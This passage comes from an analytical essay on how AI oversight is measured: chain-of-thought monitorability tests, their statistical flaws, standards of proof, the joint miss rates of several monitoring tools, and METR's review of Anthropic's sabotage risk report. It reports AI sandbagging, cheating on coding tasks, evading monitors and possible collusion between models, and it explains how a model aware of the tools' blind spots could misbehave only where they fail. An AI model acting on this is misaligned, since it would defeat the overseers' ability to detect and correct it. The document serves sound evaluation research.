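of the B answers, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates without and with the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that data of this kind can't usually identify which outcomes an intervention caused. OpenAI therefore gives the monitor full marks for sensitivity on a question if it flags at least that share of the hinted answers, whichever ones it flags.

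This is lenient when a hint has little effect. If the hint raises B from 30 to 31 percent, a monitor needs to flag only one in 31 hinted answers. Chance is also a problem, because OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hint seemed to have a positive effect. Even when a hint does nothing, about half the questions will show a small positive effect by luck.

Guan and colleagues fixed this in April 2026. They have 30 responses to each question with the hint and 30 without it. They use 60 percent of the responses to decide whether the hint had a clear effect, and calculate the score from the rest. Using the same responses for both would favor questions where chance had exaggerated the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes another developer using the same procedure on its own model.

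The repair changed one of OpenAI's results. In a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, measured monitorability had fallen late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and monitors were looking for a motive behind ordinary mistakes. The drop had made it look as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. Under the new procedure, fewer than 10 percent of the questions qualified after about step 600, so the later scores were too unreliable to report under OpenAI's rules.

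### Problems with the released tests

In August 2026, outside researchers published a critique of OpenAI's released test suite, based on their experience with it. They considered the suite a valuable advance but found further problems.

First, strict filtering leaves few questions. The hint tests covered three small DeepSeek models and used mathematics problems from AIME and MATH and science questions from GPQA. The table shows the average share of questions that passed the filter.

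| Set | Questions | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA | 445 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH | 500 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

Three percent of MATH is 15 questions. If a monitor succeeded on 12 of them, its success rate would be 80 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Different questions also qualify for different models, so two models' scores on the same set may be based on different questions. Stronger hints would make more questions usable, but a hint that strongly affects one model may hardly affect another.

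The second problem concerns coding tasks that were supposed to be impossible without cheating. OpenAI created these by taking a known solution and demanding one that was far shorter or faster. The evaluation counted any program that passed all the tests as a cheat and penalized monitors that failed to flag it.

Some of the tasks were possible. In one, the known solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a correct program in 93 characters. Programmers usually write for readability, so the length of the known solution was a poor guide to how short a program could be. Stricter limits caused a different problem. Given a limit of 20 characters, the model decided it must be a typo, raised it to 2,000 and solved the task. The critics leaned toward calling this cheating, though not the clear case of it that the test was meant to produce.

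Researchers ran the model five times on each task and read every run that passed. In one version of the speed tasks, the model passed in 14 of 125 runs. All 14 solutions were honest, but the evaluation would have counted them as cheating.

Counting honest solutions as cheats makes a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose an evaluation labels 24 solutions as cheats, but 10 of them are honest. A perfect monitor would flag only the other 14, so its measured sensitivity would be 58 percent. In the tasks with length limits, counting only unjustified cheating raised the monitor's score by about 17 percentage points. The critics used one model and their own reconstruction of the tasks, so the correction may differ for other models.

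Process tests can also underrate the monitor. If a model finds a valid solution that the experts didn't list, the test marks the monitor as having missed a step the model never took. These tests also can't measure false positives, because a wrong answer doesn't reveal which method the model tried.

The critics' broadest objection is that a high average across the suite could come mainly from tests that don't measure what a safety monitor has to do. Intervention tests measure how well a model reports what influenced it, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. Only the outcome-property tests deal directly with misbehavior, and their labels proved unreliable.

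### What stops the regress

Developers used written reasoning to check models, OpenAI built evaluations to check the monitors that read that reasoning, and the critics then checked the evaluations. If every instrument must be validated with another, the checking never ends and no one establishes an error rate.

It can end when a check rests on a fact that doesn't depend on a monitor. Anybody can count the 93 characters in the program and run it. This settles whether the task was possible, regardless of the model's written reasoning or a monitor's assessment of it. The result can then be used to check the monitor, as a known weight is used to check a bathroom scale.

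Researchers can also build cases whose answers they already know. Guan and colleagues tested their filtering rule on simulated data in which they had set the true effect of every hint to zero, so any question that passed the filter was an error. When METR hadn't given a model a hint, it knew the model hadn't used one. Neither check required a more accurate monitor than the one under test.

The checking can also stop once any remaining error is too small to change the conclusion. An error of 17 points in the labels could reverse the order of two models with similar scores. It is less likely to overturn the finding that monitors do better with the reasoning than without it, because both kinds of monitor are scored against the same wrong labels.

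METR observes that reading a model's reasoning is less useful in practice where researchers can easily find out what the model was really thinking. The cases with known answers are therefore mostly artificial. Even after all these checks, anyone who applies the measured error rates to real use must assume that real misbehavior leaves similar signs. The critics suggest collecting real incidents, which would test that assumption. Developers have such records but also have commercial reasons not to publish them.

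### Why developers treat the method as conditional

Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the monitor miss what it was built to catch, so the monitor's measured sensitivity may not hold for models trained differently. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries to avoid strong optimization pressure on the reasoning and keeps measuring monitorability as models change.

A developer can affect the reasoning without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues mention that rewards for shorter reasoning could remove important steps, and that training the final answers to please people may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New designs might let models do long reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during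 training. They also accept that some direct training of the reasoning might improve a model's behavior enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

The conditions have already begun to change. In 2026, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The size of such a drop is uncertain because, as the critics point out, different models effectively take different tests.

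Other measurements support its direction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests at UK AISI, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these is a model's need to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without written steps, earlier models could solve competition problems that take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that take about 40. Astra may no longer need written work to use many of the hints that required it in METR's experiments, so METR's 2025 figures can't simply be applied to Astra.

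In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue. They found that better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase its control over what its reasoning contains. They call measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

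People again disagree about whether the flaw disqualifies the tool or only calibrates it. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the method will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. OpenAI takes the decline seriously, but notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also notes that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, though a lower rate of misbehavior doesn't show that a monitor would notice it. TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the public dispute over Astra co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability.

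Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability a model has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output, without using a monitor or labels of misbehavior. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But it also puts optimization pressure on the reasoning, so a developer who adopts it would have to measure the monitor's error rates again, on cases not used in the training.

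## One counterexample or a combined record: which standard of proof applies

Both sides in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra accept that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. People who agree on how badly a tool works can still disagree about whether to use it, because they hold it to different standards. Some reject a method once anyone can describe a plausible way it could fail, while others keep a method with known failures if it adds to the other evidence.

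### Rejecting a method after one failure story

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a strict standard in *My research methodology* (2021). He is looking for a training method that never produces an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a method and trying to think of a plausible story in which it fails, and one such story rules the method out.

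For example, developers might train an AI by showing people videos of predicted futures and asking how good each one looks. If the AI comes to understand the world better than these people do, it could tamper with the cameras in a way they don't recognize and show them a fiction that looks better than any real future. Christiano thinks this is fairly likely eventually, but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world.

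Some stories fail that requirement. His counterexample to a later proposal was an AI that simulated the world atom by atom. He noticed that this was impossible, because a computer can't run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A version with a less detailed simulation was still possible, and he went back to improving the proposal. A critic who offers a counterexample should therefore expect people to check it as carefully as they check the tool.

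His reasons for being so strict are mostly practical. Thinking of one failure takes much less time than finding out how a method behaves in practice, and a method that survives should work even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like. The best outcome he foresees is a set of convincing arguments, short of a proof of safety, followed by years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one. That is the same kind of evidence as a red team finding nothing. He also gives about even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work matters, so he wants theoretical and empirical work to go on at the same time. His standard is for choosing which designs to develop, and it doesn't imply that a company should stop using every flawed test it has.

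### Security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a related standard in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2400}$ inputs, and $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about a one in $10^{2300}$ chance of causing misbehavior. The program could receive a billion random inputs per second until the end of the universe without misbehaving, but an attacker who understands it may still find a bad input.

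Yudkowsky stresses that the danger comes from optimization, whether or not there is a human enemy. Any process that selects for unusual outcomes can reach states that would never occur by chance. Training against a reward model reaches such states when it finds answers the reward model overrates.

His main example is a file of passwords. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia encrypts the file and hides the key, then perhaps hides that key behind another, up to seven keys. But an attacker who has found two keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add little protection. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, which lets the computer check a password but not recover it. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the disk.

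He wants a main defense that really works, "not a series of weaker fences that you think might maybe work." If an amateur applied twenty homemade codes in sequence, he expects that an intern at the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, would crack them all in an afternoon. He accepts backups to a sound defense but objects to weak defenses that replace one. Even with the hash in place, he would restrict access to the file in case somebody had secretly broken the hash.

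A single counterexample is the right standard when somebody claims a guarantee and an intelligent system may look for gaps in it. One missed attempt refutes the claim that a monitor catches all sabotage. A high average catch rate doesn't support even a weaker claim if the system can choose the kind of sabotage the monitor misses. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* treats the problem as most serious for new kinds of system under this sort of adversarial pressure. Someone who builds a simple website can look up how others have protected theirs, but nobody has established practices for containing a highly capable AI.

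The term "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who also warned in a 2010 essay that thinking only about the worst case brings a certain blindness. People who think this way can overlook that every option has a worst case, including going without the flawed tool.

### Comparing a tool with the alternatives

In a 1969 essay on public policy, the economist Harold Demsetz argued that economists should compare real alternatives with each other. He called comparing an imperfect institution with an ideal one the "nirvana approach". The Conversable Economist blog discusses the essay in *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes the three fallacies he thought this approach encourages: assuming that the grass is greener elsewhere, that improvements have no cost, or that people could be different from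 how they are.

All three turn up in disputes over AI tools. OpenAI's switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro is an example of greener grass, since nobody had yet examined Pro's grading as closely. Somebody who demands human labels for every verdict may forget what the labels cost. And people who argue for dropping all imperfect tests may assume that companies would wait for better ones, when the companies might release their models untested.

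Comparing real alternatives is harder than recommending the comparison. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) finds it ironic that Demsetz, two years before his essay, wrote a paper on property rights that appeared to compare several institutions but analyzed only one. People who defend a tool as "better than nothing" make the same mistake if they have never measured how well they would do without it.

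Scott Alexander describes a related fault in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines an official in charge of science who keeps rejecting evidence that minimum wages help the economy, demanding first a stricter significance level, then a randomized trial, then protection against publication bias. Each demand is reasonable, but the official then accepts a nonsignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that minimum wages do harm. Alexander's test is whether critics apply the same standard to all claims, including the ones they like. He doesn't object to a statistician who is equally strict about everything, so his criticism doesn't apply to Christiano, who holds his own proposals to the same standard.

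Nanda, of Google DeepMind, does make this charge in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), against a view he used to hold. On that view, a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would have a much harder time faking its internal processes, so only interpretability can show whether it is safe. Nanda accepts the doubts about judging a model by its outputs, but argues that interpretability has equally deep problems. Its best tools make errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily show that they haven't missed it.

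He expects neither approach to become highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough. He roughly defines "highly reliable" as having a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He therefore recommends a portfolio of imperfect defenses, in which interpretability is useful as a "de-correlated signal" because its errors differ from those of the other tools. The tools are worth having even if they don't work on a superintelligence, because earlier systems could also be dangerous and should be easier to control.

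A commenter on his post explained why the errors might differ. Companies work hard to make a chatbot's answers seem friendly, which may teach the model to give reassuring answers when asked about its goals. That effort may affect the model's activations less. But it could also cause errors in every tool that relies on the model's answers.

### What three imperfect tools miss together

Suppose three tools each miss 20 percent of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same model in only 0.8 percent of cases ($0.2^3$). This is the best argument for a portfolio, since no single tool needs a miss rate that low.

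Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases a shared cause defeats all three tools. For instance, the model might recognize all of them as tests. Each tool still misses 20 percent overall, so it must miss one ninth of the remaining cases, because $0.10 + 0.90 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.20$. The share that all three miss is then

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101,$$

or 10.1 percent, more than twelve times the figure for independent tools. For $k$ tools that each miss a share $m$ of cases, with a shared cause in a share $c$, the formula is

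$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^k.$$

| Cases in which a shared cause defeats every tool | Missed by one tool | Missed by all three | Missed by all of six such tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 20% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Measuring each tool separately would give a 20 percent miss rate in every row, so it couldn't distinguish the rows. Measuring the tools in pairs would help. Two independent tools would miss the same 4 percent of cases, but a shared cause of failure in 10 percent of cases would raise that to 11.1 percent. In a trial on 200 models with planted problems, that means about 22 joint misses instead of about 8. But the trial can reveal only causes present in the planted models, so if none of them recognizes tests, it won't show what happens when a model does.

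The arithmetic also supports Nanda's emphasis on different kinds of error. If a shared cause makes the three tools miss together in 10 percent of cases, adding a fourth tool of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only from 10.1 to 10.0 percent. Adding a less accurate tool, one that misses half of all dangerous models but whose misses are unrelated to those of the other three, lowers it to 5.1 percent.

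A portfolio of tools produces more false alarms than a single tool. If each of three tools wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, and their errors are independent, about 14 percent of harmless models will get at least one flag. Investigators have to clear those flags, and if they become too used to dismissing them, they lose much of the portfolio's benefit.

These calculations treat the 10 percent as fixed. A model that knew what all three tools missed could misbehave only in those circumstances, and the tools would then miss nearly every attempt. The seven keys fail for the same reason. A low joint miss rate is therefore good evidence against accidental problems, or against misbehavior by a model that doesn't know the tools' weaknesses.

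### The combined case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a real example of a combined case. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible." METR, which had access to passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, agreed with this conclusion and graded the four main claims behind it in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

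| Anthropic's claim | Does METR agree? | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently | Mostly | Significant issues |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Yes | Sufficient |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
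| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Yes | Significant issues |

Anthropic says that none of the first three claims is enough by itself. It compares the problem to judging a person, whose brain nobody can scan for deception. It relies on "converging sources of evidence," including the model's training, its behavior in simulations and real work, a search of its activations, and its limited skill at sabotage. In the SHADE-Arena test, researchers tell a model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning.

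The claims in this list are less independent than they look. The second reassures only someone who also accepts the third, because a model that could hide its goals would pass the assessment too. METR could therefore agree that Anthropic had found nothing and still doubt how much that meant. It expected the model to recognize many of the staged scenarios, and thought Anthropic should have analyzed more deeply how that recognition affected the model's behavior.

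Another possible shared cause is the use of Claude to check Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the training tasks for incentives to seek power, scored many of the behavioral tests, and monitored employees' use of Anthropic's programming assistant. If it had a blind spot, all three checks might share it. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the models were covering for each other. Its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings, some picked at random, and had not found many important misses. METR recommended using several language models for important reviews and having people verify their judgments.

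Anthropic then applied this evidence to eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as hiding security holes in code. For each, it graded how much reassurance every mitigating factor provided. It rated the model's lack of harmful inclinations as a "strong" factor for three of the eight: slow and widespread underperformance on safety research, corruption of later models' training data, and manipulation of government decisions. METR agreed outright that the risk was small for the other five, but only "mostly" agreed for these three because those conclusions relied so heavily on the alignment assessment.

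Doubts about one line of evidence weakened some conclusions more than others. METR called none of its objections "critical", meaning severe enough to make it reject the main conclusion. But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR also reacted sensibly when Anthropic told it privately that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A flaw in one test can change both how people interpret its result and how much they trust the rest of the record.

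### Which assumption a bad result refutes

Some of METR's evidence conflicted with Anthropic's account. While measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of runs.

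Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why results like these seldom settle an argument. Physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They test it together with assumptions about their instruments and the conditions of the experiment:

$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2) \rightarrow O.$$

If $O$ doesn't happen, at least one of $H$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ is false, but logic doesn't determine which.

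Here, $H$ might be that training gave the model an honest character, $A_1$ that the assessment would notice the main kinds of misbehavior, and $A_2$ that an honest character would carry over to long programming tasks. The cheating shows that at least one of these claims is wrong, and two different responses fit the observations. Anthropic attributed the misbehavior it knew about to overeagerness to complete assigned tasks, which leaves most of $H$ intact. METR was more inclined to doubt $A_1$, and concluded that similar or worse behavior might remain undiscovered.

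Defenders of a tool can excuse any failure by blaming another assumption. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. A good repair makes new predictions, at least some of which turn out to be right, while a bad one only explains away the failure that prompted it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but they never found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

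Anthropic's explanation can be tested in the same way. If the model takes unauthorized actions only because it is too eager to help, clear instructions not to do so should make it stop. Anthropic reports that different prompts reduced some of this behavior in programming, but not when the model operated a computer through its screen. The explanation may still be right, but it has to be extended to cover why instructions work in one setting and not the other. If the extended explanation also predicts what will happen in a third setting, the repair is what Lakatos called progressive.

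By the same standard, blaming the scores for the failures of sparse autoencoders is an excuse until somebody proposes a better score and predicts how trained and random networks will differ on it.

### Whether the test would have caught the error

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. She calls such a test severe. When a test either finds a problem or doesn't, its severity is close to its sensitivity to that problem, so the same test can be severe for one error and useless for another.

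Anthropic's survey of its staff was not a severe test. METR points out that five of the 16 participants initially said Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, with three calling this likely within three months and two saying it was already possible. All five changed their answers to no after follow-up questions, and METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt. The later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Surveying more employees in the same way wouldn't fix these problems.

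The automated audit has a better record, because Anthropic had tried it on models with known faults. In one exercise, it found 7 of the 10 strange behaviors that researchers had given to an older Claude model. If hidden sabotage were as easy to find as the average behavior in that exercise, the audit would miss it about 30 percent of the time. But one of the three it missed was passive underperformance on research, which could pass for lack of skill. This closely resembles the first of Anthropic's eight dangers, so the audit is least able to detect problems where Anthropic relies on it most.

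Weeks of public use are a severe test for misbehavior that is frequent and easy to notice, but a weak one for a model that misbehaves rarely or waits for a better opportunity. This evidence also becomes available only after release, which is awkward for anyone who has to approve the release. METR could use it in March because Anthropic had released the model in February.

### Counterexamples inside a combined case

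A developer can combine imperfect evidence and still say which single discovery would call its conclusion into question. Anthropic listed several in advance. One is a study in which a deliberately misaligned model, no more capable than Opus 4.6, gets past every method in the audit and carries out one of the eight kinds of sabotage. Another is a score above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena. A third is a new use of a model that fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully observe, in a setting where one of the eight dangers clearly applies. Any of these would put the conclusion in doubt until Anthropic investigated further.

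The first item is close to Christiano's standard, although it requires a working example, whereas he would accept a plausible story. That standard is appropriate here because the claim that a model can't hide its goals from the audit is close to a guarantee, and the model being audited is the one that might find the gap. The claim that overall risk is very low doesn't depend on a guarantee, so one missed case of cheating lowers confidence in it without refuting it.

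METR wanted more commitments of this kind. It objected that Anthropic had made few predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail at, so almost no result could have proved the company wrong about the model's limits. METR also complained that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities sabotage would require, but it dropped this related complaint in its second review, which covered the revised report it received on March 3. The evidence concerned one model at one level of ability, so it might have supported a different conclusion two months earlier or later. METR notes that Anthropic's claims about automated research cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not Claude Mythos Preview.
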